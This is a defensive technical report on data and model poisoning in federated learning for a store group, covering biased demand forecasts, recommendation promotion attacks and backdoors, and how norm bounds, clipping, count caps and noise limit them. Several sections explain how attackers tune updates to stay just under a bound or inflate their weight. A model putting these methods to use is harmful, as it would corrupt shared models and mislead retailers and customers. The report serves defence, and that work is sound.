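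*Data Poisoning* (Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2024) explains that an electricity demand forecast that is too high can make operators start generators they don't need, while one that is too low can force them to cut off some customers. In a shop, the equivalents are overstock and empty shelves. The sign to look for in the business figures is a skew in the same direction across many stores, towards either waste and markdowns or lost sales.

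Forecasts are vulnerable to small changes because order sizes depend directly on the predicted number. A slightly higher forecast leads to a slightly larger order for every product, every week, whereas a slightly lower fraud score has no effect unless it crosses the threshold. The attacker may need to change very little of the model, since many forecasting networks end by adding a constant to a weighted sum, and raising that constant raises every forecast by the same amount.

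A simple model shows how far the bias can build up. Let $e_t$ be the amount by which the shared model over-forecasts in round $t$. One of the 20 nodes adds $a$ to the constant in every update. The 19 honest nodes see that the forecasts are too high, and each corrects a fraction $r$ of the error. Then

$$e_{t+1} = e_t + \frac{a - 19\,r\,e_t}{20}$$

and the bias settles where the two forces balance, at $a/(19r)$. With $a = 2$ and $r = 0.1$, it levels off at about 1.05 and gets 90% of the way there in 23 rounds. If the model forecasts units sold per day, a product that sells ten a day would be over-ordered by roughly 10%. The attacker's update could have a norm of about 2, the same as an honest one.

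The correction is weaker when the attacker pushes forecasts down, because a store cannot record sales of goods it did not stock. If demand is 12, the forecast is 10 and the store stocks 10, it records sales of 10 and the forecast appears perfect. $r$ in the formula is then close to zero, and the bias keeps growing. A group that trains on sales without adjusting for days when stock ran out would be much more exposed to under-forecasting attacks.

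### What electricity data show about poisoned forecasts

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested small constant changes of this kind in *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Learning for Residential Short-Term Load Forecasting*. They used half-hourly readings from 30 Irish households, three of which added 0.2 to their model parameters in every round. Under plain averaging, this shifts the shared model's parameters by 0.02 per round, or by 20 over 1,000 rounds if nothing counteracts it. They argue that such changes accumulate when the same attackers contribute to every round.

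Dong and colleagues' own design has no coordinator. A random subset of households exchanges parameters in each round, so an attacker is often left out. The model's error rose by only 9% over more than 1,000 rounds of attack, but that error is the distance between the model's parameters and their best values, so it doesn't measure how wrong the forecasts became. A store group in which all 20 nodes take part in every round resembles the arrangement that Dong and colleagues consider vulnerable.

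Husnoo, Anwar and colleagues (2022), in *A Secure Federated Learning Framework for Residential Short Term Load Forecasting*, measured how poisoning affects load forecasts. They used a year of half-hourly readings from the Australian electricity distributor Ausgrid and divided 210 households evenly among ten nodes. They tested data poisoning, which alters the training inputs, and model poisoning.

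As a defence, each node sent only the sign (plus or minus) of each entry in its update, with some noise for privacy. The coordinator then took the median sign for each parameter. This works like an extreme size limit, since every node gets one equal vote per parameter. The table gives the mean absolute percentage error, the average size of the error as a percentage of actual consumption.

| Compromised nodes, of 10 | Data poisoning, plain average | Model poisoning, plain average | Data poisoning, signs only | Model poisoning, signs only |
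|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 9.7% | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| 1 | 18.2% | 20.1% | 10.1% | 9.9% |
| 2 | 25.7% | 27.1% | 12.2% | 10.8% |
| 3 | 38.9% | 42.2% | 17.3% | 14.1% |

One compromised node in ten doubled the error under plain averaging. Sending only the signs of the updates prevented nearly all of that damage, but with three compromised nodes the error was still 14% to 17%. Husnoo and colleagues describe this as fairly stable, though a stock planner would surely notice an error that large.

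Data poisoning did almost as much harm as model poisoning here, but it was far weaker in the image and text experiments. One plausible reason is that a false reading can be any number, while a false label can only swap one class for another. If this holds for retail, a store employee who can enter absurd sales figures threatens a forecasting model more than one who mislabels refunds threatens a fraud model.

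The exact figures warrant caution because the paper does not state how large the manipulations were. It also reports a third attack, in which compromised nodes coordinated but did less damage than in the uncoordinated attacks. With two compromised nodes, the error was 19.3%, compared with 25.7% and 27.1% for the uncoordinated attacks. Coordination should not make an attacker weaker, so the attacks probably differed in strength as well as in kind.

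The basic mechanism should apply to retail too, because sales forecasting uses similar networks and averages updates in the same way, and a group of ten nodes is realistic. The defence is less likely to work as well, because both studies removed most of the legitimate differences between nodes. Husnoo and colleagues assigned households to nodes at random, and Dong and colleagues chose 30 households from a single cluster with similar consumption. If stores differ as much as a ski shop and a beach kiosk, a majority vote on each parameter could override the unusual store's update.

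Many retail products sell nothing on most days, and a percentage error is undefined when actual sales are zero. Promotions cause jumps in sales that resemble poisoned records. A shop's spare stock absorbs a small forecast error for a few days, while a power grid has to balance supply and demand continuously.

Even in the power industry, Agah and colleagues found much less work on poisoning than on attacks that feed false data to a finished model. They attribute this to an assumption that training is secure. They cite one earlier attack on federated load forecasting, in which compromised nodes sent poisoned parameters. The researchers who studied that attack proposed grouping similar updates to detect the poisoning.

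### Recommendation: moving one product to the top

An attacker might poison a recommendation model to get one product into the short list that each customer sees. A supplier might pay a franchisee to do this, or a franchisee might do it to promote a product with a high margin. The rest of the list can stay sensible, so customers may notice nothing unusual and ordinary accuracy tests may not detect the change.

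Recommendation models represent every customer and every product by a short list of numbers called an embedding. In the simplest version, the model scores a product for a customer by multiplying the matching entries of their embeddings and adding the results. A customer with the embedding $(0.9,\ 0.4)$ and a product with $(0.1,\ -0.2)$ give a score of $0.09 - 0.08 = 0.01$, so the model would not recommend the product. If an attacker changes the product's embedding to $(0.8,\ 0.5)$, the score rises to $0.72 + 0.20 = 0.92$. It also rises for every other customer with similar tastes.

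In a federated recommender, users' embeddings normally stay on the nodes, while product embeddings are shared, so most attacks act through the product embeddings. *Preventing the Popular Item Embedding Based Attack in Federated Recommendations* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures an attack's success by the exposure ratio, which is the share of honest users who see the promoted product in their top $K$ recommendations, excluding those who had already interacted with it.

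Zhang and colleagues also explain why defences that work elsewhere fail here. A node trains a product's embedding only if the product occurs in its data. The products that attackers want to promote are usually unpopular, so few honest nodes send changes for them. Defences such as the median rely on honest values outnumbering poisoned ones, but for an unpopular product the poisoned ones may be the majority.

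A limit on the norm of the whole update has a related weakness. Suppose an honest store's update has a norm of 2, spread evenly over 400 products, so that each product's part has a norm of $2/\sqrt{400} = 0.1$. An attacker can put the full 2 into a single product and push it 20 times harder than an honest store does, without exceeding a norm bound of 2. If only two honest stores sell the product, their updates can do little to offset the attacker's. Limiting each product's part separately would remove this advantage, but the attacker would still be one of only three nodes influencing that product's part of the model.

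### From PipAttack to attacks on chosen groups of customers

The attacks differ mainly in how the attacker finds out where to move the product's embedding. The attacker can't see other customers' embeddings, so each attack uses a substitute for them.

| Attack | How it promotes the product | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|
| PipAttack | Makes its embedding resemble those of popular products | How popular each product is |
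| FedRecAttack | Estimates customers' embeddings and moves the product towards them | Some customers' past interactions, such as public reviews |
| A-RA and A-HUM | Alter the shared network that computes scores | Nothing extra, but the model must have such a network |
| PIECK | Finds popular products by watching training, then uses either of the first two methods | Nothing extra |

PipAttack also keeps the poisoned update close to an ordinary one to avoid detection, according to *A Scenario-Oriented Survey of Federated Recommender Systems* (2025). Zhang and colleagues, who designed PIECK, consider PipAttack and FedRecAttack unrealistic because an attacker would not normally have the necessary information. That objection is reasonable for an anonymous phone user, but a franchisee knows what sells in the store and probably sees the group's bestseller list, so PipAttack's requirement is easy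 to meet in retail.

PIECK exploits the fact that popular products' embeddings change more during training, and keep changing for longer, than those of other products. The attacker compares the versions of the shared model it receives in successive rounds and picks out the products whose embeddings changed most. One variant then makes the promoted product's embedding resemble theirs. The other, more effective variant uses those embeddings to approximate customers' embeddings, which tend to lie close to them.

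Zhang and colleagues tested PIECK on two kinds of recommender and three real datasets, against six general defences. They report that existing defences were ineffective, including those that normalise the size of updates and those that filter out unusual ones. Their own remedy adds two penalties to the training on honest nodes, which discourage the model from letting a product imitate popular ones or letting popular products stand in for customers. Every honest node must run the new training code, but it doesn't have to reveal its updates to anyone.

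A still newer attack promotes a product to one group of customers only. Yan, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Spattack*, give the example of advertising health supplements to older people. The attacker starts with a few products that the target group tends to buy, such as medicines and walking canes, and works in two steps:

1. The attacker invents customers who bought those products, and others who bought random products, and computes embeddings for both. The method forces the two sets of embeddings apart and adds similar products to the first set to make it more realistic.
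2. The attacker moves the promoted product towards the first set and away from the second, adjusting the balance between the two aims as training proceeds.

Yan and colleagues report that the attack worked well on three real datasets even when only 0.1% of users were malicious, with little effect on users outside the target group. They also claim that it withstands mainstream defences. The attack would be difficult to notice in figures for the whole customer base. Suppose, for illustration, that the target group makes up 5% of customers and the share of them who see the product rises from 1% to 50%. The share among all customers would rise from 1% to only about 3.5%. To notice the attack, a retailer would have to track exposure separately for each customer group.

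Size limits have a poor record against these attacks, but researchers still work on them. The *Scenario-Oriented Survey* lists one defence for systems where users exchange updates directly, without a coordinator. This defence clips each user's update and transmits only part of it. The survey also describes HidAttack, which learns by trial which poisoned updates work best, so an attacker using it would adjust to a fixed limit.

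A store's update, unlike a single user's, combines the purchases of many customers, and all 20 stores would contribute to the embedding of a common product such as milk. Such products would have the honest majority that PIECK's targets lack. Regional specialities, new products and franchisees' own lines may not, since perhaps only one or two honest stores sell them. These are also the products that a supplier or franchisee would most want to promote.

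### The missing test on real stores

None of these attack experiments used data from real stores or franchisees, though other experiments may have. The forecasting studies used household electricity readings, and Nayak's fraud records are synthetic. Yan and colleagues used real data, including film ratings and activity on the games platform Steam, but it came from individuals rather than shops.

This gap would be easiest to close for forecasting. Someone could rerun Turazza and colleagues' experiment on public Walmart data, with one to nine compromised stores pushing the forecasts up or down by a few percent, and measure the bias in each honest store's orders. The test would not cover individual products, and it would have to simulate the effect of empty shelves. A convincing fraud test is harder because it needs data on confirmed frauds from several companies, which have good reasons not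 to publish it.

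## Setting a limit on the size of each update

Model replacement works because plain averaging accepts an update of any length. A coordinator can prevent it by enforcing a norm bound, which is the largest norm an update may have. The procedure has six steps:

1. Run trial rounds with trusted nodes and record the norm of every update.
2. Choose a bound near the top of the honest range.
3. Decide whether to shorten updates that exceed the bound (clipping) or discard them (rejection).
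4. Apply the bound at the coordinator, before averaging.
5. Log every norm and note which nodes exceed the bound.
6. Review the bound as training converges, and whenever the season, the model or the training settings change.

### The clipping formula and its guarantee

Clipping shortens an update without changing its direction. With a bound of $C$, the coordinator replaces the update $\Delta_k$ from node $k$ with

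$$\tilde{\Delta}_k = \Delta_k \cdot \min\left(1,\ \frac{C}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert}\right)$$

where $\lVert \Delta_k \rVert$ is the norm of the update. If the bound is 2, the update $(6,\ 8)$, which has a norm of 10, becomes $(1.2,\ 1.6)$. An update of norm 1.3 passes unchanged.

Let $p$ be the node's weight in the average, so that the node contributes $p\,\tilde{\Delta}_k$ to the new shared model. Then

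$$\lVert \tilde{\Delta}_k \rVert = \min(\lVert \Delta_k \rVert,\ C) \le C$$

$$\lVert p\,\tilde{\Delta}_k \rVert = p\,\lVert \tilde{\Delta}_k \rVert \le pC$$

Whatever the node sends, it moves the shared model by at most $pC$ in one round.

With a bound of 2 and a weight of 1/20, a compromised node can move the model by at most 0.1 per round. An attacker who stays within the bound therefore needs at least 50 rounds, almost a year of weekly training, to move the model a distance of 5, which model replacement does in one round.

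The guarantee covers only how far the node's own updates can move the model. Honest updates might point the same way, and an owner of four stores can move the model by 0.4 per round and cover the distance in 13 rounds. If the coordinator multiplies the average by a step size before adding it to the model, the limit is multiplied by the same amount. *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping* (Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues, 2019) tested step sizes up to ten times larger than usual, because clipping shortens the average update and can slow training. A group that triples its step size to make up for clipping also triples the distance an attacker can move the model in each round.

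The coordinator has to clip the updates itself. In the system Andrew and colleagues designed to protect users' privacy, each phone clips its own update, but a compromised node would skip that step. Secure aggregation prevents the coordinator from clipping individual updates, so nodes have to prove cryptographically instead that their updates are within the limit.

Before computing a norm, the coordinator should also refuse any update that contains an infinite or undefined number. An infinite entry makes the norm infinite, which reduces the scaling factor to zero, so the formula multiplies infinity by zero. The result is undefined, and including it makes the average for that parameter undefined too.

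### A node that inflates its record count

The limit $pC$ depends on the weight $p$ as much as on the bound $C$, and a coordinator that weights nodes by record count usually relies on the counts they report. If all 20 stores have equally many records but the attacker's store claims ten times as many, its weight rises from 1/20 to 10/29. It can then move the model by up to 0.69 per round and needs only 8 rounds to cover a distance of 5. A high enough claim brings the weight close to 1, which reduces this to 3 rounds.

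Shi, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, call this a weight attack. They consider it more practical when the attacker has few records but claims as many as everyone else. A coordinator would probably notice a much larger claim and demand proof.

Their experiment had 20 nodes, as in the running example, and all of them took part in every round. Honest nodes had 2,500 pictures each. The attackers had 100 each but claimed 2,500. With eight attackers, accuracy fell by about 20% even though the coordinator used defences that discard outlying updates. Attacks that falsified labels or reversed updates reduced accuracy by only 2% to 5% against the same defences. The attackers in the weight attack trained normally, so the damage came from giving full weight to updates based on very little data. Shi and colleagues did not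 test a norm bound, but one would probably not help unless those updates were also unusually long.

Equal weights remove any benefit from inflating a record count, but they also give a store with 100 records the same influence as one with 2,500. A group that weights by records has to cap or verify the counts. *Towards Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting* (Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler, 2022) truncates the counts that nodes declare before using them as weights. If the coordinator caps every count at twice the median, the lying store's weight is at most 2/21. It can then move the model by 0.19 per round and needs 27 rounds.

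A franchisor can often verify record counts too, since it may already receive sales figures for calculating royalties. However, the cap is the more important of the two measures, because a flagship store that really has ten times the usual number of records also has a weight of 10/29, and whoever compromises it doesn't need to lie about the count.

### Measuring honest norms and choosing the bound

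A group can't copy a suitable bound from another system, because the norm of an update depends on the model, the amount of data at each node, and the number and size of the training steps. Across six public tasks, Andrew and colleagues found norms ranging from 0.22 to 135, even after leaving out the lowest and highest tenth of updates. A group should measure its norms again whenever it changes the model, the amount of data at each node, or the number or size of the training steps.

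An attacker who takes part in the trial rounds can send updates with large norms so that the group sets the bound too high. The group should therefore run the trial on machines it controls, such as those in company-owned stores. The trial should include some stores with unusual data, or the measured range of norms will be too narrow. Replaying last year's records week by week would also show how norms change during sales and holidays.

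A reasonable starting point for the bound is the norm that 90% of honest updates do not exceed. In the experiment in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), the bound that worked was about 1.5 times that value. The paper gives no method for choosing a bound and describes how to learn one automatically as an open question.

The group can also work backwards from how often it tests the model. If it runs thorough tests every $T$ rounds and wants to keep the attacker's total push between tests below a distance $D$, the bound has to satisfy

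$$C \le \frac{D}{pT}$$

With $D = 1$, $T = 10$ and $p = 1/20$, the bound is 2. $D$ is hard to estimate. One way is to plant a backdoor in a private copy of the model and measure how far the parameters move, but an attacker may find a backdoor that moves them less. If the formula gives a bound far below the norms of honest updates, testing more often is better than clipping every store's updates heavily.

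### Clipping, rejection and the log

Sun and colleagues treat clipping and rejection as equivalent against an attacker who knows the bound, because such an attacker always sends an update just within it. Whether to clip or reject matters more for updates from honest or faulty nodes.

Clipping keeps the direction of an honest store's large update, while rejection discards the whole update. Rejection is better for a store that reports sales in cents instead of euros, because clipping would cut its update from norm 100 to norm 2 but still add a meaningless change to the model in every round.

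Rejection can also increase an attacker's weight. Suppose a holiday sale pushes the updates from 12 honest stores over the bound, and the coordinator averages the remaining eight. A compromised store among the eight then has a weight of 1/8 instead of 1/20, so it can move the model by 0.25 instead of 0.1. The coordinator can prevent this by still dividing by 20, which counts each rejected update as zero.

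For most groups, it makes sense to combine clipping and rejection. In the running example, the coordinator could clip updates with norms between 2 and 10, reject anything longer, and contact the store that sent it. Even if the store is honest, an update more than five times the bound of 2 is more likely to come from a fault than from unusual data.

The coordinator should log each update's norm before clipping, because the clipped values can't show that honest norms have risen above the bound. A store that exceeds the bound once may have run a promotion, but one that exceeds it every week needs a closer look. If most stores exceed it in the same week, the likely cause is the season or a software release. A store whose norm stays just under the bound while the other stores' norms fall also deserves attention, since an attacker who knows the bound would want to send updates as large as it allows.

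### Fixed bounds and bounds that follow the median

The norms of honest updates usually shrink as the model converges and grow again when customers' behaviour changes. Someone has to reset a fixed bound to keep up with these changes, but an adaptive bound follows them automatically. *An Adaptive Differentially Private Federated Learning Framework* (2026) describes a simple way to do this, using the median norm of one round as the bound for the next.

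The table shows how far one node of weight 1/20 could move the model per round under each method. The norms are illustrative, and the last column assumes the bound has caught up with the current median.

| Period | Median honest norm | Attacker's limit, fixed bound of 2 | Attacker's limit, bound at the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weeks | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| Weeks before Christmas | 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
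| Model nearly converged | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.025 |

Before Christmas, the fixed bound cuts a typical honest update in half, so the model adapts slowly to the new demand. The median bound lets the model adapt faster, but it also lets an attacker send an update twice as long as the fixed bound allows. After the model converges, the fixed bound is too loose, because an attacker can send an update four times as long as a typical honest one.

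Andrew and colleagues designed an adaptive bound for systems where the coordinator should not see individual norms. Each node reports only whether its norm was within the current bound, and the coordinator adjusts the bound by

$$C_{t+1} = C_t \cdot e^{-0.2\,(b_t - 0.5)}$$

where $b_t$ is the share of nodes that answered yes. The bound rises when fewer than half did and falls when more than half did, so it settles at the median. It can rise by at most about 10.5% per round. Going from 1.5 to 4 would take at least ten rounds, and a group that trains weekly might catch up with the Christmas rush only after it had ended.

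An attacker can falsify these reports, but needs many nodes to move the median far. If one of 20 nodes always reports that its update exceeds the bound, the bound settles where 10 of the 19 honest nodes are within it, at the 53rd percentile of honest norms instead of the 50th. Five such nodes can push it to the 67th percentile. Only an attacker with more than half of the nodes can make the bound grow without limit.

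Other statistics are much easier to manipulate. If 19 nodes send updates of norm 1.5 and one sends an update of norm 100, a bound set at the mean would be 6.4, more than four times the norm of the other 19 updates. If the bound were set at the 90th percentile of each round, three attackers among 20 nodes could make it as high as they liked. *Adap DP-FL* (2022), which limits the influence of individual records to protect privacy, gives each node its own bound, based on the average size of that node's training steps in the previous round. If a coordinator applied the same idea to whole updates, an attacker could send one enormous update to raise its own bound enormously for the next round.

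Fixed bounds were more reliable than adaptive ones in a large deployed system. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, trained more than twenty models for Google's phone keyboard. For the British English model, they let an adaptive bound run until the estimated median settled, then fixed the bound at 5. Fixed bounds gave similar or slightly better accuracy overall, while one adaptive run for German made no progress in its first 1,000 rounds. These systems also add a lot of noise for privacy, in proportion to the bound, and Xu and colleagues warn that large initial noise can ruin a run. A group that clips without adding noise would avoid that problem.

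Lowering a fixed bound later in training can also help. Andrew and colleagues report that McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017) improved a language model's accuracy by reducing the bound after some initial rounds (*Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*).

A store group would probably do best with a fixed bound based on measured norms, a scheduled review, and a separate busy-season bound taken from last year's replay. An attacker cannot shift a fixed bound between reviews. At each review, the group should measure norms at trusted stores again, because an attacker could otherwise push the bound up by raising one node's norm a little every month.

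### Separate bounds for each layer

A neural network consists of layers, each with its own parameters. If the only bound is on the whole update, an attacker can concentrate all of the permitted change in one layer, such as the final one, which turns the network's internal results into a forecast or a fraud score. Separate bounds for each layer prevent this.

If layer $l$ has the bound $C_l$, the norm of the whole update is at most

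$$\sqrt{C_1^2 + C_2^2 + \dots + C_L^2}$$

If each of five layers has a bound of 2, the total norm can reach $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5, more than double the original limit. To keep the total within 2, each layer needs a bound of $2/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.89. A node with weight 1/20 can then change any single layer by at most 0.045 per round.

Limiting each layer separately also distorts honest updates more than limiting the update as a whole. If nearly all of an honest update lies in one layer, the coordinator shortens that layer's part and leaves the rest alone, which changes the update's direction as well as its length. A seasonal change in demand could have this effect if it mainly changes the final layer.

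*Exploring the Limits of Differentially Private Deep Learning with Group-wise Clipping* (2022) compared per-layer bounds with a single overall bound in private training, without any attackers. Constant per-layer bounds tended to do worse than the single bound, while adaptive ones matched or beat it. Adaptive per-layer bounds can be manipulated in the same way as other adaptive bounds, and the group has to monitor one for every layer. They seem worthwhile mainly when tests show that an attack can succeed by changing a small part of the model.

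### What clipping costs an unusual honest store

Clipping does little harm on average. Andrew and colleagues compared training with and without clipping on six tasks, adding no noise. Clipping improved the results on three tasks and made them slightly worse on two. But a loss at the few nodes whose updates are clipped most often can go unnoticed in an average over all users. In a retail group, these nodes are likely to be flagship stores and new regions.

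The limit mainly slows a new region's influence on the shared model. Suppose the region's first updates have a norm of 6 because the model was not trained on data from customers like its own. With a bound of 2, the coordinator scales each update down to a third of its size, so the region needs about three times as many rounds to have the same effect on the model.

Clipping may also permanently reduce the influence of a store whose customers will always be different. For example, a model might have a single parameter whose best value is 0 for 19 ordinary stores and 20 for the flagship. In each round, every store sends an update equal to half the distance from the current value to its own best value. Without clipping, the shared model settles at the average of the stores' best values, 1.

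With a bound of 2, the flagship's update is always 2 instead of nearly 10. The shared model settles where the other stores' updates cancel it, so that

$$19 \times 0.5\,w = 2, \qquad w \approx 0.21$$

The flagship has lost about four fifths of its influence, although its data are genuine. Setting the bound at the median update size is worse in this example, because the ordinary stores' updates shrink as the model approaches 0. The bound shrinks with them, and the flagship ends up with no influence. Differences between real stores would keep the median above zero, but the bound would still reduce the flagship's influence.

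*Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) describes a similar problem in the theory of training. If the bound always stays at the same percentile, clipping can cause an error that remains however long training continues. Changing the percentile over time can control this error.

Some stores exceed the bound because they train for more steps, which is easier to fix. If every store goes through its data once per round, a flagship with ten times the usual number of records takes ten times as many steps, and its update may be the largest for that reason alone. Giving all stores the same number of steps would remove this difference without loosening the bound.

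A higher bound for the flagship alone is riskier, since anyone who compromises that store also gets the higher bound. Letting the flagship adjust its copy of the finished model to its own data is usually safer, because this does not affect the other 19 stores. For a new region, the group could allow a higher bound for a limited number of rounds while someone checks the updates by hand.

To see how the bound affects accuracy, the group has to compare each store's error with and without it. If the bound makes the ski shop's forecasts worse but leaves the group's average error the same, it is too tight for that shop.

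### Sun and colleagues: a bound of 3 worked and 5 did not

Sun and colleagues ran the standard experiment on norm bounds, using handwritten digits from 3,383 people. Each person was a node with roughly 100 pictures, and 30 nodes took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to read 7s written by certain people as 1s. Honest nodes could also have correctly labelled examples of those same 7s, which makes the attack harder.

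One attacker took part in every round and knew the limit. It trained a backdoored model, repeatedly pulling the parameters back so that the final update fit within the limit. In most rounds, 90% of updates from honest nodes had norms below 2.

Sun and colleagues tested bounds of 3, 5 and 10. With 30 nodes per round, these let the attacker move the model by about 0.1, 0.17 and 0.33. A bound of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy, but a bound of 5 did not stop it until they also added noise.

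The bound that failed was only two and a half times the norm that most honest updates stayed below, and a group might easily choose such a bound to avoid limiting the updates from its unusual stores. The attacker's limit of 0.1 per round is the same as in the running example, and the honest norms are similar. A bound of 2 might still fail to stop a backdoor in a refund model, because how far an attacker must move the parameters depends on the model and the backdoor.

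### Naseri and colleagues: less protection on text

*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2020) repeated the digit experiment and added three datasets, one of pictures and two of text. It used 2,400 nodes for the digits and again put one attacker in every round. But its digit backdoor was different, and was meant to make the model read any picture with one white pixel in the corner as a 0.

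The table shows the attack success rates after 300 rounds. The numbers in brackets are the norm bounds.

| Data | What the attacker wanted | No defence | Bound only | Bound and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Pictures with a white corner pixel read as 0 | 88% | 7% (3), 37% (5) | 16% (5) |
| CIFAR-10 pictures | Red cars labelled as cats | 90% | 26% (10) | 14% (10) |
| Reddit comments | Chosen endings for three sentences about London | 78–83% | 60–70% (10) | 55–60% (10) |
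| Sentiment140 tweets | Tweets with "I feel great" rated negative | 95% | 43% (15) | 35% (15) |

The digit results agree with those of Sun and colleagues, since a bound of 3 nearly eliminated the backdoor and a bound of 5 left a substantial part of it. On text, the bound reduced the success rate, but the attack remained practical, because a backdoor that works 60% of the time would still be very profitable for a refund fraudster who can try again.

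The comparison does not prove that text models are harder to protect. Relative to the norms of honest updates, the bound of 10 or 15 for text may have been looser than the bound of 3 for digits. The attacker also had about 10% of the average in the Reddit experiment, compared with about 4% in the digit experiment, because only about ten nodes took part in each Reddit round. But the attacker's share cannot fully explain the results, because it was only about 1% in the Twitter experiment. Honest users also rarely write the attacker's exact sentences, so their training may do little to correct the backdoor.

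In all four cases, the bound alone had no significant effect on ordinary accuracy. It did lower accuracy when Naseri and colleagues increased the number of attackers. In one test, 100 nodes all took part in every round, as they would in a store group, and half of them were attackers. On the digits, a bound of 5 cut the attack's success rate from 98% to 47% and ordinary accuracy from 96% to 91%. On the CIFAR-10 pictures, again with half the nodes compromised, the success rate fell only from 85% to 68%, and ordinary accuracy fell from 86% to 78%.

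Norm bounding had mixed results in a more recent test. *SABRE-FL* (Khan, Chandio and Anwar, 2025) studied nodes that jointly adapt a large pretrained image model by training only a short list of numbers, which is fed into the model with each class name. A quarter of the nodes poisoned their own training pictures with an almost invisible pattern. Norm bounding lowered the attack success rate on three of five datasets, at best from 42% to 22%. The rate rose on the other two, from 16% to 23% and from 35% to 38%. The attackers did not also multiply their updates, so the bound had little excess size to remove.

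### Adding noise after clipping

Sun and colleagues called their second defence weak differential privacy. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that a model reveals little about any one participant. Systems provide it by clipping each update and then adding enough random noise to hide each participant's contribution. The weak version follows the same steps with much less noise, because the noise is meant only to disrupt a backdoor. Naseri and colleagues confirm that it does not protect privacy, since the small amount of information revealed in each round adds up over hundreds of rounds.

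In Naseri and colleagues' digit experiments, adding noise at a bound of 5 lowered the attack's success rate from 37% to 16%. A bound of 3 without noise lowered it to 7%, so a group should try tightening the bound before adding noise. On the Reddit comments, noise lowered the success rate by only 5 to 10 percentage points, and the share of words the model predicted correctly fell from 20% to 17%.

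The right amount of noise is hard to choose. Sun and colleagues give a variance of 0.025 per parameter in their text, but their graph labels 0.025 as $\sigma$, the usual symbol for the standard deviation. If 0.025 is the variance, the standard deviation is about 0.16, over six times as much noise. The norm of the noise also grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so even the smaller value would give a norm of about 2.5 in a model with 10,000 parameters and about 25 in one with a million. In Nayak's simulated fraud model, clipping and noise together left recall very low, which shows what can happen when the noise is too strong for a small model.

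Full differential privacy gave better protection than a norm bound alone but reduced accuracy more. In Naseri and colleagues' test on the digits, the coordinator added enough noise for a formal privacy guarantee. The attack's success rate fell to 6%, but accuracy on ordinary inputs dropped to 78%, compared with about 90% under a norm bound alone.

Nodes can also add noise themselves during training. In tests, when the attackers skipped this step and the honest nodes did not, the backdoor worked better than with no noise at all, because only the honest updates became less precise. A group that wants to use noise as a defence against poisoning should therefore have the coordinator add it.

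## How much protection a size limit gives

A norm bound prevents an attacker from replacing the shared model in one round, but researchers disagree about how well it works against an attacker who stays within it. Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded that a bound protects large deployed systems about as well as far more elaborate defences. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single attacker among 20 nodes could defeat any bound loose enough to be usable. Both results are probably right, because they concern different attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues studied attackers who control a tiny fraction of thousands of phones and want to make the model less accurate, while *Hammer and Anvil* covers one node in a small group that plants a backdoor. A retail group is much closer to the second case.

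### Thousands of nodes: less than one point of accuracy lost

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on three public datasets. They split FEMNIST (handwritten characters) across 34,000 simulated nodes, CIFAR-10 (pictures) across 1,000, and Purchase (shoppers' records with 600 yes-or-no features) across 5,000. The coordinator sampled 50 nodes per round for FEMNIST and 25 for each of the other two.

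The attacker, which knew the norm bound, trained its copy of the model to increase the error at every step, then scaled the resulting update until its norm equalled the bound. With 1% of the nodes compromised, this reduced accuracy by less than 1 percentage point in most settings. Two more complicated defences, the trimmed mean and multi-Krum (which averages only the updates that lie close to one another), did about equally well. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of the nodes compromised, accuracy fell by less than 5 percentage points under the norm bound and did not fall under the other two defences. Slow poisoning within a bound can therefore add up, even when so few nodes are compromised.

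Plain averaging with no defence also did better than earlier research had suggested:

| Data | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% of nodes | Model poisoning by 0.01% of nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 pictures | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

These figures come from the paper's introduction and are less reliable than they look. For FEMNIST, the introduction gives losses of 10 points from model poisoning and 2 from data poisoning, but the results section gives about 2 and 5. Also, 0.01% of the 1,000 nodes in the CIFAR-10 test is a tenth of a node, so a single attacker there would make up 0.1%.

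The way Shejwalkar and colleagues measure damage also makes plain averaging look more robust than it is. They record the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, so a model that reached 83% and then collapsed would still score 83%. One oversized update is enough to ruin an undefended model, but if 0.01% of 34,000 nodes were compromised, the coordinator would select one of them in only about one round in 200. The model would therefore have plenty of time to reach a good score first.

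One reason to use a simple norm bound is that it takes little computation. Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, which means about 12.5 million comparisons when 5,000 phones report in a round. A retail group with 20 stores has only 190 pairs to compare, so it has no computational reason to rely on a norm bound alone.

### Twenty nodes: one attacker gets past the bound

Fenaux and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among 20 nodes, with about 2,400 pictures each, and tried to plant a backdoor. They counted a defence as broken once the attack success rate exceeded 50%. A single attacker reached a success rate of 99.6% with no defence and 90.5% with a norm bound. Eight attackers reached almost 100% despite the bound.

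The model's ordinary accuracy was 87.9% with the bound and one attacker, compared with 83.0% for the undefended model under attack. A coordinator watching only this figure would see no sign of a problem and would conclude that the bound was working very well.

The attacker only has to train a backdoored update and scale it to the norm bound, as Shejwalkar's attacker did with an untargeted one. Fenaux and colleagues say that only a very small bound would stop this, and that such a bound would greatly reduce accuracy. They don't report which bounds they tried or what accuracy each gave, so it is unclear how close the tightest bound came to working.

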